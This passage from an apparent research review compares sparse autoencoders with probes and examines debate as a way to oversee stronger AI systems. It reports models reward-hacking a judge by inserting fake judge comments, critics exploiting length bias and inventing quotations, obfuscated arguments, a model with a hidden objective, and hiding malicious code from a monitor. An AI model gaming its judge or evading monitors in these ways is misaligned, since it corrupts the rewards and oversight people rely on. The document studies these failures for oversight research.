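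In eight other tasks, the test examples differed systematically from the training examples, for instance by being in a different language or by naming cartoon characters instead of historical figures. The autoencoder probes often did worse than logistic regression on these tasks, partly because they used irrelevant features. For example, the eight features used by a probe for the phrase "living room" included one for mentions of living rooms and another for materials used in scientific experiments.

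The researchers had a language model rank the features by relevance and kept only the top one. This raised the probe's AUC by 0.024 on the living-room task and by 0.052 on another, while a third task seemed to need all eight features. (AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.) Being able to prune a probe by reading its features is a real advantage, but here the pruning mostly repaired a weakness that the ordinary probe had to a lesser degree.

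Smith and colleagues focused on one safety task, detecting harmful requests to Gemma-2-9B. Some of these requests were disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The training set had 4,046 examples, and the test set had 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some harmless test examples looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous-sounding request in capital letters.

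The ordinary probe had an AUC of 0.999 on these unfamiliar examples. No single autoencoder feature could fit the training data. Classifiers using about 20 features could, and they did well on similar test data, but they were distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar examples, where the team had expected them to have an advantage. The autoencoders had been trained on general text, so the team trained them further on chat conversations, which closed about half of the gap.

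No method can beat 0.999 by a useful margin, so the autoencoders could at best match that score on this task. The size of their loss is still informative because of a further experiment, in which the team trained an ordinary probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction x̂ instead of the activations x. The probe's AUC fell by 0.048 on unfamiliar examples, or by 0.039 with the extra chat training, but by less than 0.003 on examples like those in the training set. The autoencoder therefore discards some of the information that identifies harmful requests in new settings, and choosing features more cleverly cannot recover it.

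Smith and colleagues also cite work from Apollo Research in which probes beat sparse autoencoders at detecting deception, and work from Anthropic in which autoencoders were slightly better at detecting biological misuse. Anthropic's classifier used each feature's highest value in the prompt, which helps when the evidence is spread over many words. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this approach can beat a probe that uses only one position, but does not consistently beat one that also uses the whole text.

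### Steering with AxBench

AxBench, which Wu and colleagues released in January 2025, tests both detection and steering. They used two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer, and had a language model write 144 training examples for each concept. To test steering, they gave the model ten instructions per concept and tried 14 strengths. They used five of the instructions to choose the best strength and the other five to score it. The table gives averages over the four layers. Steering scores run from 0 to 2.

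| Method | Uses labelled examples | Detection (AUC) | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | No | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA finetuning | Yes | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Yes | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Yes | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its published label | No | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen using the examples | Yes | 0.917 | 0.157 |
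| Probe | Yes | 0.940 | 0.098 |

ReFT-r1 is Wu and colleagues' own method, which learns a single direction for both detection and steering. Its score shows that changing activations can work much better than the sparse autoencoder results suggest.

The probe was one of the best detectors but steered worse than the autoencoders. A direction that separates two sets of texts does not necessarily make the model write about the concept. The finding that probes beat sparse autoencoders therefore applies to detection, while the baselines to beat for steering are prompting and finetuning.

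AxBench's detection test was also fairly easy. A classifier that ignored the model and only counted the words in each text scored 0.914. Using the labelled examples to choose an autoencoder feature raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, which suggests that many of the features' published labels were poor. But this barely beat counting words, and choosing features this way did not improve steering.

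Labels also affected the steering test because Wu and colleagues took their concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for the autoencoders' own features. This favours the autoencoders, since each concept should have a feature of its own. But if a label is wrong, its feature is tested on a concept it doesn't represent. Wu and colleagues accept that the labels, which often describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas, partly caused the autoencoders' low scores.

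Poor labels don't explain why the gap grew with model size. Averaged over two layers, prompting's steering score rose from 0.71 on the 2-billion-parameter model to 1.07 on the 9-billion-parameter one, while the autoencoders stayed at about 0.165. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and each layer had its own set of concepts. But the argument for continuing work on the new method depends on it improving faster than the baseline as models grow, and these results suggest the opposite.

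### Better features, easier concepts

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen reported much better steering on Gemma-2-9B with autoencoders from the same public collection. They started from the features instead of a list of concepts, and matched them to the tags that users give their Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured the share of each post on which it was active, and looked for tags that this share predicted well. They ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts, removed features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.

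One of the selected features represented alcohol. With this feature turned up, the model correctly explained how to say "good evening" in French, then added a reminder to drink responsibly. The answer lost a point for fluency and scored 1.5. With a feature for China turned up, the model recommended the Forbidden City when asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, and the answer scored 0.

On several forums, the average steering score came close to LoRA's AxBench score of about 0.6 on this model, but prompting still did better. The paper's full title says that sparse autoencoders "can outperform simple baselines". They do outperform difference-in-means, which scored 0.32 and 0.16 on the two layers of the same model in AxBench, but they don't outperform prompting, which is even simpler.

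Wu and colleagues report that in AxBench they chose the steering strength separately for every concept and scaled it by the feature's highest activation. Jørgensen and Hansen say instead that AxBench used one strength for all features, whereas they chose a strength for each. Given the procedure Wu and colleagues describe, the two studies do not differ in this respect.

Jørgensen and Hansen chose strengths more carefully. They tried 20 strengths on 20 instructions, using 15 instructions to choose the strength and five to score it, and repeated this with different splits. In AxBench, the choice depended on only five answers per strength and could easily have been wrong. Jørgensen and Hansen also set a feature's strength to a fixed value, while Wu and colleagues, in AxBench, added the feature's direction to the activations. But neither change seems to account for much of the improvement. When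 Jørgensen and Hansen steered 100 randomly chosen features towards their Neuronpedia labels, the scores were largely consistent with AxBench's.

The choice of features mattered more. The features that Jørgensen and Hansen selected steered better than random ones, even with their old Neuronpedia labels. This supports the view that AxBench underrated sparse autoencoders by testing many features that steer badly or have misleading labels.

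But the concepts had also become easier. Prompting, which doesn't use the features, scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on AxBench's concepts. LoRA would probably have improved too, but Jørgensen and Hansen reused its old score instead of running it on the new tags. They therefore compared autoencoders on easier concepts with finetuning on harder ones. Testing both on the same tags might still show the autoencoders close to LoRA, or it might show most of the old gap.

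The selection also favours the autoencoders in the benchmark lottery. In AxBench, every method has to produce a given concept, while the new procedure searches through many features and tags and keeps the pairs that fit best. Someone who needs a particular concept, such as deception, may find that no feature fits it well. The procedure also relies on tagged posts, so it loses the advantage of not needing labels. Jørgensen and Hansen could have used the same posts to compute a difference in means for each tag, which would have shown whether the autoencoder added anything beyond the labels.

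The study has some strengths that many attempts to rescue a losing method lack. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their procedure on one layer and seven forums, and kept another layer and four more forums for checking. They also report that they could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well. Their most convincing result is that the selected features came close to prompting on the rating for whether an answer contains the intended concept. This suggests that a feature that is active on posts about a subject often does make the model write about that subject. They consider this more useful for research than for products, because steering is still a form of "controlled damage" to the model.

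Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, reports that steering beat prompting on a narrower task. The model writes one question about a topic, and steering has to make the question a particular type, such as one about causes or alternatives. Morise combines many features (100 on Gemma-2-9B) to bring their rates of activity closer to those in thousands of example questions of the right type. On that model, steering did better than a prompt instruction for five of the seven types.

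The method also worked on Llama-3.1-8B with an autoencoder Morise trained, so Jørgensen and Hansen may have failed on that model because of the autoencoder they used. But Morise reports the best score over a range of steering strengths, and a single prompt has no strength to adjust. If Morise had tried as many versions of the prompt, the best one might have scored as well.

### Finding concepts that nobody has named

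In all these comparisons, the researchers knew which concept they wanted. *Position* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts. Someone auditing a model for unfairness might use them to find an unsuspected source of bias, and a medical researcher might use them to find something in patients' records that predicts their health. On this view, losing to a probe is weak evidence about the autoencoders' main use, because nobody can train a probe for a concept they haven't thought of.

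The argument is sound within its limits, and AxBench's costs strengthen it. Generating an example cost less than $0.00006, so 144 examples for each of 16,000 concepts would cost less than $140. Avoiding the need to label examples is therefore not worth much when people can already name the concept. If sparse autoencoders justify the effort of training them, it will probably be by finding concepts that nobody would have thought to name.

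Discovery also needs baselines, however. Kantamneni and colleagues found an autoencoder feature that picked out ungrammatical sentences in a well-known dataset about as accurately as the dataset's own labels, because so many of those labels were wrong. They then got similar results from an ordinary probe by searching a large collection of text for the passages that activated it most, although the discovery had seemed to require an autoencoder. For a fair test, researchers would have to give simpler methods the same time and effort, including asking a language model to read the data and list what it finds.

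In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, tries to identify the problems where interpretability has an advantage. He argues that standard machine learning works better for problems that people can readily detect from a model's behaviour. Detecting harmful requests may be one of these, since people can read a request and label it.

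Interpretability has a better chance when the labelled data doesn't separate the concept from other traits. Suppose every harmful request in a training set is also rude. A probe could learn to detect either harm or rudeness, and tests on similar data would not show which. Someone who could read the features might see that the classifier relied on insults and remove that feature, without needing an example of a polite harmful request. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Marks and colleagues that used autoencoder features to find and remove bias in a classifier. The question-mark feature that Smith and colleagues found in their harmful-request data was a similar case, though they suspect simpler methods would also have found the problem.

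In *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, Marks proposes testing whether an insight is real by using it to solve a problem, even a toy one, that nobody else can solve. A method with a low average score can pass this test if it can do something no other method can. Google DeepMind later adopted a related policy of checking interpretability projects against proxy tasks.

Auditing games are an attempt at such a test, and Smith and colleagues list auditing among the few promising uses of sparse autoencoders. In a game Anthropic ran in 2025, researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and sparse autoencoders were among the tools they used. But teams also found useful evidence by searching the training data and prompting the model, so the result doesn't show that anyone needed an autoencoder.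 A stronger test would give some teams every tool and others every tool except the autoencoder, then compare how often and how quickly each group found the objective.

### What random directions can do

A sparse autoencoder that has found a model's concepts should do much better than one whose directions are random. Korznikov and colleagues checked this by training three handicapped versions:

- one kept the dictionary's directions at random values;
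- one let each direction move only slightly from its random starting point, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated);
- one kept the encoder's weights random, so training could adjust only the thresholds and the dictionary.

Gemma-2-2B's activation space has so many dimensions that two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given concept being within reach of any of the 73,728 directions, which could each move only slightly, is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This version therefore had practically no way to learn the model's individual concepts.

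A handicapped autoencoder nevertheless did as well as the fully trained one on a test of editing facts, scoring 0.73 against 0.72. The test tries to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. In detecting a concept with a single feature, the best handicapped version scored 0.69 and the trained one 0.72. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

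Across different layers, models and autoencoder designs, the trained versions were significantly better at reconstructing activations in all 30 comparisons, at detection in 21 and at editing in 20. But the differences were often small, and Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these tests can't show whether an autoencoder has found meaningful features. They describe this as a criticism of the tests and not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

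The criticism weakens the evidence for autoencoders more than the evidence against them. A good score on these tests is no longer much reason to think that the features are real, but probes still detected harmful requests better than autoencoders did, whatever the features represent. The criticism also suggests extending Jørgensen and Hansen's study by running their procedure on a handicapped autoencoder. If it found features that steer the model nearly as well, the original result would be due to the search through features and tags. If it found hardly any, that would be good evidence that the autoencoder had learned something in training about how the model works.

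### Which faults better training could fix

Smith and colleagues warn that it is extremely hard to tell a fixable problem with sparse autoencoders from a fundamental one. Some problems are clearly fixable, since extra training on chat conversations closed half of the gap on harmful requests and better selection of features improved steering. Smith and colleagues also point to a newer design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, which made good progress on feature absorption. In feature absorption, a general feature stays inactive on some cases it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead.

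In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) try to find the deeper problem. They first give a reason to expect that a good sparse method could do things a probe can't. A model with more concepts than activations has to let the concepts' directions overlap, and the overlap can mislead a probe when concepts appear in new combinations.

For example, suppose a model stores three concepts in two numbers. The directions are (1, 0) for weapons, (0, 1) for instructions and (−0.6, −0.8) for fiction, and each concept is either absent or present at strength 1. The training texts combine weapons with instructions, or instructions with fiction. A probe that detects weapons whenever the first number is above 0.5 classifies all of these texts correctly. But a story about weapons produces (1, 0) + (−0.6, −0.8) = (0.4, −0.8), and the probe misses it. A method that uses all three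 directions can identify both weapons and fiction, because no other combination of the concepts adds up to those numbers.

The difference could be large in real models. For a model with a million concepts, 100 of them active at a time, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that a nonlinear method needs about 920 activations to recover the concepts, while a linear one such as a probe needs about 20,000. A typical language model has 4,096. These figures are only a rough guide, because the formulas behind them leave out constant factors and assume well-spread directions. Still, they show why someone might expect sparse methods to overtake probes on unfamiliar data, despite the results so far.

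To test this, Barin-Pacela and colleagues built artificial activations from known directions and kept certain combinations of concepts out of the training data. They used an established algorithm called FISTA to work out which concepts were present. When given the true directions, it was about 97% accurate on the new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. The task was therefore solvable, but sparse autoencoders did no better on it than probes.

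An autoencoder could fail here because its dictionary is wrong, or because its single-step encoder misidentifies which features are present. Barin-Pacela and colleagues separated the two by keeping the dictionary and replacing the encoder with FISTA, an iterative algorithm. This made no meaningful difference, because many of the learned directions were far from the true ones and a better encoder couldn't make up for that.

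In the paper's abstract in the conference proceedings, Barin-Pacela and colleagues instead blame the encoder and report that replacing it helps substantially, even with the autoencoder's own dictionary. The full text describes the experiment and its results in detail, so it is probably more reliable, but the contradiction is a good reason for someone else to repeat the work. If the encoder were at fault, people could keep their existing autoencoders and use more computation on each input. A bad dictionary is harder to fix, because someone has to find a better way to learn it.

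Barin-Pacela and colleagues tried an older method, which alternates between computing the strengths with FISTA and improving the directions. With up to 500 concepts, it beat the probe on new combinations, 92% to 83% at its best. As the number of concepts grew, it learned the directions less well and fell behind the probe. In a smaller test with 100 concepts, it recovered nearly all of them from about 1,000 training examples, whereas more data did not fix the autoencoders' poor performance. So at least part of the autoencoders' trouble comes from how they learn, not from the idea of describing activations with a few features.

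The older method also did well on real activations. Across eight text-classification tasks on Gemma-2-2B, it averaged 95.8% accuracy, against 95.6% for a probe and 94.6% for a sparse autoencoder. It beat the autoencoder on all eight tasks and the probe on six. Its lead over the probe is too small to matter much in practice, but its lead over the autoencoder is further evidence that better training would help. The tasks did not test new combinations of concepts, where the method's advantage should be largest. Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that tests such combinations with ordinary text.

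Good results on artificial data may not carry over to real models. One autoencoder design, TopK, recovered nearly every feature in the simplest of Korznikov and colleagues' artificial tests, but on real activations it did no better against its handicapped versions than the other designs did against theirs. Artificial data contain a correct dictionary because the researchers put one there, and a language model may not have one. Smith and colleagues are unsure whether true concepts of this kind exist. Paulo and Belrose, cited by Jørgensen and Hansen, found that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. This could mean that the training is unreliable, or that the activations can be divided up in many equally good ways.

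Even if the model does have a true dictionary, harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. What counts as harmful depends partly on the labellers' judgement. An ordinary probe can add up thousands of weak clues to match that judgement, while a sparse classifier can use only a few features.

Repeating Smith and colleagues' test of harmful requests as dictionaries improve could help distinguish these explanations. If poor training is the main problem, a better dictionary should lose less of the information that the probe uses, and a classifier with a few features should come close to the probe's performance on unfamiliar jailbreaks. If harmful intent is spread over many concepts, a probe on the reconstructed activations would improve, but the classifier with a few features would still perform worse. In that case, further work on dictionaries might make sparse autoencoders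 better for exploring models but not make them better detectors than probes.

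## Debate against simpler ways of supervising a stronger model

Debate has done better against its baselines than sparse autoencoders have against theirs, though its results depend heavily on who judges and what the judge can see. There is also a more precise argument that debate will keep working as AI systems become more capable.

### Why debate might scale

Someone who checks a model's answers alone will find it harder with each more capable model. In debate, a second system as capable as the first helps the judge, so the help improves along with the model being checked. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A beginner can't tell whether a champion program's move is good, but can watch the program play another copy of itself and see which has the higher score at the end.

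The judge's share of the work stays small because each debate follows a single line of argument. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below a billion. One debater, Alice, states a total and how many of the primes lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, points to that half. Alice then splits that half in two, and so on. After about 30 splits a single number is left, so the judge only has to do some simple sums and check whether that number is prime.

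Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with the handwritten digits of MNIST. The judge was an image classifier that could see only six pixels of each digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, it identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. When two programs took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong digit it had named in advance, the right digit won 88.9% of the time. Part of this gain came from narrowing the judge's choice to two digits. When the dishonest program didn't have to name a digit and won if the judge made any mistake, the honest program won 74.4% of the time. The programs also couldn't lie about the pixels themselves, which makes the game much easier to judge than an argument in words.

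The theory needs a competent judge as well as capable debaters. Irving and colleagues expected that, above some level of judging ability, only the debaters' ability limits what debate can do. They did not know whether people are above that level, since people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe.

### When nobody can find the flaw

The theory also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Without it, a dishonest debater can win with an argument so complicated that nobody can find the mistake in it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

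*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains the problem with another example about primes. Alice claims that a very long number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that she is wrong but doesn't reveal the factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. To show which claim is false, Bob would have to factor the number, and there is no known efficient way to do that. If he guesses, he will probably pick a range where Alice is right and lose the debate, even though both know her answer is wrong. Obfuscated arguments also arose spontaneously in earlier experiments where people debated physics questions, so the problem isn't confined to cryptography.

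*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presented an earlier solution, in which the debater with the right answer can expect to do better even if its computing time is limited. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check. For a large computer program, that would mean documentation that answers every plausible objection to every part of the code. This loses the main attraction of the original proposal, that the judge could settle a huge question by looking at a small part of it.

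Prover-estimator debate is designed to keep the debate short. Alice splits her claim into parts, and Bob states how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks one part and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that part. If she is right about the direction, her reward is proportional to the size of Bob's error. Suppose one of ten parts is false, neither debater knows which, and Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. Alice gains very little from the false part because she can't locate it. She will probably pick a true part, where Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1, and if she does the same at the next level, his estimate is off by at most 0.01.

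However, Bob can use the same tactic against an honest Alice by expressing a little doubt about every part of a correct argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues can therefore guarantee her a win only if her argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. For example, suppose that two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works. The claim that most of the studies find this has ρ = 4, so 5% doubt about each study creates at most 20% doubt about the claim. A chain of 20 steps that must all be right has ρ = 20, so 5% doubt about each step could leave no confidence in the conclusion.

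If Alice can't find a stable version of a correct argument, the protocol rejects it. Getting no answer is safer than getting a wrong one, but these rejections could make debate useless for questions that depend on long chains of reasoning. The guarantees also have practical drawbacks. The limit on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each split. That factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. An honest Alice's guaranteed payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1) for a debate with d levels, which is 1/4,096 for ρ = 4 and five levels. A reward that small could easily be indistinguishable from noise during training.

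The theory is still changing. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in their main theorem caused by a faulty definition of stability. The experiments that follow all used simpler kinds of debate, so they don't test either of these solutions.

### The early experiments

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people debate questions about long texts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither one nor two rounds of argument significantly improved the judges' accuracy in that study. In 2023, Michael and colleagues hid the text from the judges and found that debate between people beat consultancy, but debate between copies of GPT-4 did not.

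Language models then succeeded in the same kind of test. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave the debaters a story that the judge could not see. They made the debaters more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and having another model choose the best, or by having a model criticise a draft and the debater revise it. Debate helped the judges, especially when the debaters were more persuasive.

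Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank when judges could see everything the debaters could. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tested this on mathematics, code, logic and questions about images. On these tasks, debate also did not consistently beat having the judge answer the question directly.

One explanation is that debate had mainly helped judges by supplying evidence from the hidden text. A person overseeing a very capable system may have all the relevant documents and still not understand them, and quotations won't help them understand.

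The choice of baseline also affected these results. Suppose a judge accepts a consultant's answer 80% of the time, whether or not it is true. If the researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, the judge will be right 50% of the time. If the consultant chooses its own answer and is right 80% of the time, the judge will be right 68% of the time. Debate could therefore beat the first kind of consultancy and lose to the second without any change in the judge.

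However, assigning wrong answers reveals a danger. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, note that many of the judges' errors in Michael and colleagues' consultancies happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent would have had a reason to point out that evidence.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model with 8 billion parameters by having it debate copies of itself. The model became more convincing, winning 67% of its debates against the average debater in their sample, and the judge became more accurate. But explicit refutations, the central idea of debate, did not yet seem to affect the judge's decisions. The judge also did better with several consultancies combined than with one, so some of the benefit of debate may have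 come from reading more than one argument.

### When a critic helps the judge

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested debate without either of these advantages. The judge could see the whole problem, and the baseline was open consultancy, with no assigned answers. In the debates, a critic read the first model's answer and chose whether to agree with it. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, in which a model has to work out a rule and use it to fill in a grid.

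The judges were scored by macro-F1, which averages one score for recognising right answers and another for recognising wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 problems correctly. A judge that approves every answer is right 70% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.41 because it never identifies a wrong answer.

The first two columns of figures show how many problems each model solved alone. The last column covers a sample of the judge's correct verdicts and shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself instead of relying on what it had read.

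| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves | Judge solves | Gain from debate (points of macro-F1) | Judge checks: consultancy, then debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
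| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |

Debate clearly helped in three of the five pairings. A simpler prompt for the judge cut the first gain to 7.3 points, mainly because consultancy did better, but the gain remained statistically significant. The differences in the other two pairings were small and could easily be due to chance. On code, adding a second independent consultant did not close the gap, so extra reading alone does not explain the gains there.

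Where debate helped, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected about as many right ones as before. For example, a critic can name an input on which a program fails, so the judge only has to check that input instead of searching for one. Wrong approvals matter especially in training, because a model rewarded for wrong answers learns to produce more of them.

Elasky and colleagues found that in all three successful pairings, the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the answer, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two pairings, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen pairing's critic was only 0.7 points better. The judges in these two pairings also did less checking when they had a critic, and often just summarised what the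 critic had said.

A company can measure both conditions before using debate if it has some problems with known answers. Showing that the stronger model is better at checking answers than at producing them isn't enough; this was true in all five pairings.

### Why five pairings don't show a trend

The three pairings that gained were also the most capable of the five, as advocates of debate would hope. But if three gains were scattered at random among five pairings, they would fall on the three most capable one time in ten. Capability also varied with the task, because only the two strongest pairings did the puzzles. Both gained, so the puzzle results don't show the level of capability below which debate stops helping. Of the three pairings that worked on code, only the most capable gained, and one success is too few to establish a trend.

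The debater and the judge also both changed from one pairing to the next, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the capability gap between them. The difference between their solving rates is a rough measure of that gap, and on code, larger differences didn't bring larger gains. The pairing with the largest difference, about 13 points, gained nothing, while the one with the smallest, 8.5 points, gained the most. Both puzzle pairings had much larger differences and both gained, but that could be due to the task.

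Elasky and colleagues rightly call their two conditions a hypothesis. They identified them from the same five pairings the conditions are meant to explain. Both conditions also held or failed together in every pairing, so we can't tell whether one alone would be enough.

Even if the conditions are right, they don't settle whether debate will work better on more capable systems. Elasky and colleagues cite a finding by Saunders and colleagues that larger models are better critics but also write answers that are harder to criticise. As models become more capable than their judges, critics will probably know better than the judge more often, but the judge may also become less able to check what they say.

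### People and AI models as judges

Most of these experiments used AI models as judges, but the original proposal was for human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate or a consultation, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the consultant.

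Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). This is encouraging because neither side had a hidden text to quote from. But about half of the improvement only brought the judges up to the 50% expected from guessing. They started below that level because the experiment deliberately included many people with mistaken beliefs about the topic.

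The comparison with consultancy is also less clear than it looks. The difference of about nine points between the final scores could well be due to chance, since the percentages fit groups of 92 judges for debate and 80 for consultancy. The consultant also argued for the wrong statement half the time, so judges who always believed it would have scored 50%, close to the actual consultancy score.

A weighted vote among several judges worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. That is still far too low to rely on for a verdict about a dangerous system. A reward that is right 65% of the time can be useful in training if its errors are random, but systematic errors are a greater risk because a model can learn to exploit them.

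Debate had mixed results with AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not quite statistically significant. Both models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to learn from debate than people did, and more chances to be misled by it. Carro and colleagues conclude that results from AI judges may not carry over to people, or vice versa. Cheap experiments with AI judges are therefore a risky way to predict how well debate will help human overseers.

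### What changes when debaters train to win

Irving and colleagues proposed debate mainly as a way to train models, but most of the later experiments only used it to evaluate finished answers. The method's advocates therefore chose training as a test of debate before anyone knew the result.

Kenton and colleagues ran such a test at Google DeepMind in 2026. They used reinforcement learning, where a model produces many answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to give answers like those that earned high rewards. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, another AI model acts as the judge and assigns the rewards. The model being trained can then learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of improving at the task, which is called reward hacking.

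The model, from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family, solved difficult mathematics problems, and a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its answers. The judge did not change during training. In the baseline, the judge read only the solution. In debate, it also read a critique by a second copy of the model. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution, and if six of them accepted it, the solver got a reward of 0.75 and the critic got 0.25. The rewards from both roles were used to train the same model. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

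Without a critic, the model soon learned to cheat. It added comments to its solutions that appeared to come from the judge, and by 30% of the way through training it did this about 90% of the time. The judge's reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Rewards kept rising while the number of correct answers fell.

With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer and the model kept most of what it had learned. The model's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, the best result available, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the baseline. The two-point gain is small, but Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy did not collapse afterwards, since a company without an answer key would not know when to stop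 training.

Some of this stability may come from slower learning rather than from the critic. To keep the two roles balanced, the researchers cut the learning rate for debate to a quarter of the baseline's, and only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. A model that learns more slowly may also take longer to discover the judge's weaknesses. Training the baseline at the same slow rate would show how much of the difference comes from the critic.

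The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques, and the judge, which was biased towards long answers, sided with it on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead to this kind of exploitation unless researchers restrict the debaters. A limit of up to 150 words prevented it, but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Even with the limit, the critic learned to quibble about the wording of problems, despite an instruction to accept correct solutions.

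They then made the judge weaker by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to 50 words. Reward hacking began sooner, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for much of the judge's weakness. A reply had made no difference with the ordinary judge, which agrees with Elasky and colleagues' finding that rebuttals added nothing. This is some of the best evidence that a longer debate can compensate for a wider gap between model and judge. The arguments were less reassuring, because the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, while the solver replied with capital letters and accusations.

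A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in 2026 had a less favourable result. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with false objections and reward hacking got worse. They suspect that Wells and colleagues' problems were too easy, leaving the model little to learn about solving or criticising them. This explanation is reasonable, and researchers could test it by running both training procedures on the same set of easy and hard problems. Both studies used mathematics, where every answer is either right or wrong. Nobody knows yet whether a critic would restrain reward hacking as well on questions of judgement, where a persuasive objection is harder to distinguish from a correct one.

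### Rating overseers and the systems they oversee

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured oversight across a range of capabilities by treating it as a game between a guard, which oversees, and an opponent that tries to defeat it. They gave each model one rating as a guard and another as an opponent, using the Elo system from chess. The guard's chance of winning is

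p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)),

where E_G is the guard's rating and E_H is the opponent's. Equal ratings give the guard a 50% chance. A guard rated 100 points lower has a 36% chance, and one rated 400 points lower has a 9% chance.

They compared these ratings with each model's general Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected a model's rating in a game to stay flat until the model was capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and then level off once it played as well as possible. A simple counting game showed all three stages. For the oversight games, they used a statistical test to decide which stages the results supported.

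In debate, the judge was the guard and the debaters were its opponents. More capable models were better judges on most question sets but no better at winning debates, which is what an overseer would want. The results were less favourable in a game where one model hides a malicious change in a program and another looks for it. The guards' ratings hardly rose with general ability, while the attackers' rose steeply, mainly because stronger attackers more often produced a change that worked, not because their changes were harder to spot.

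However, the rising line for judges doesn't show that debate itself becomes more useful, since a more capable judge may just know more of the answers. Engels and colleagues compared debate with other games, not with simpler ways of judging the same questions. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to rate the same judges with consultancy, or with no arguments at all.

### Overseeing in steps

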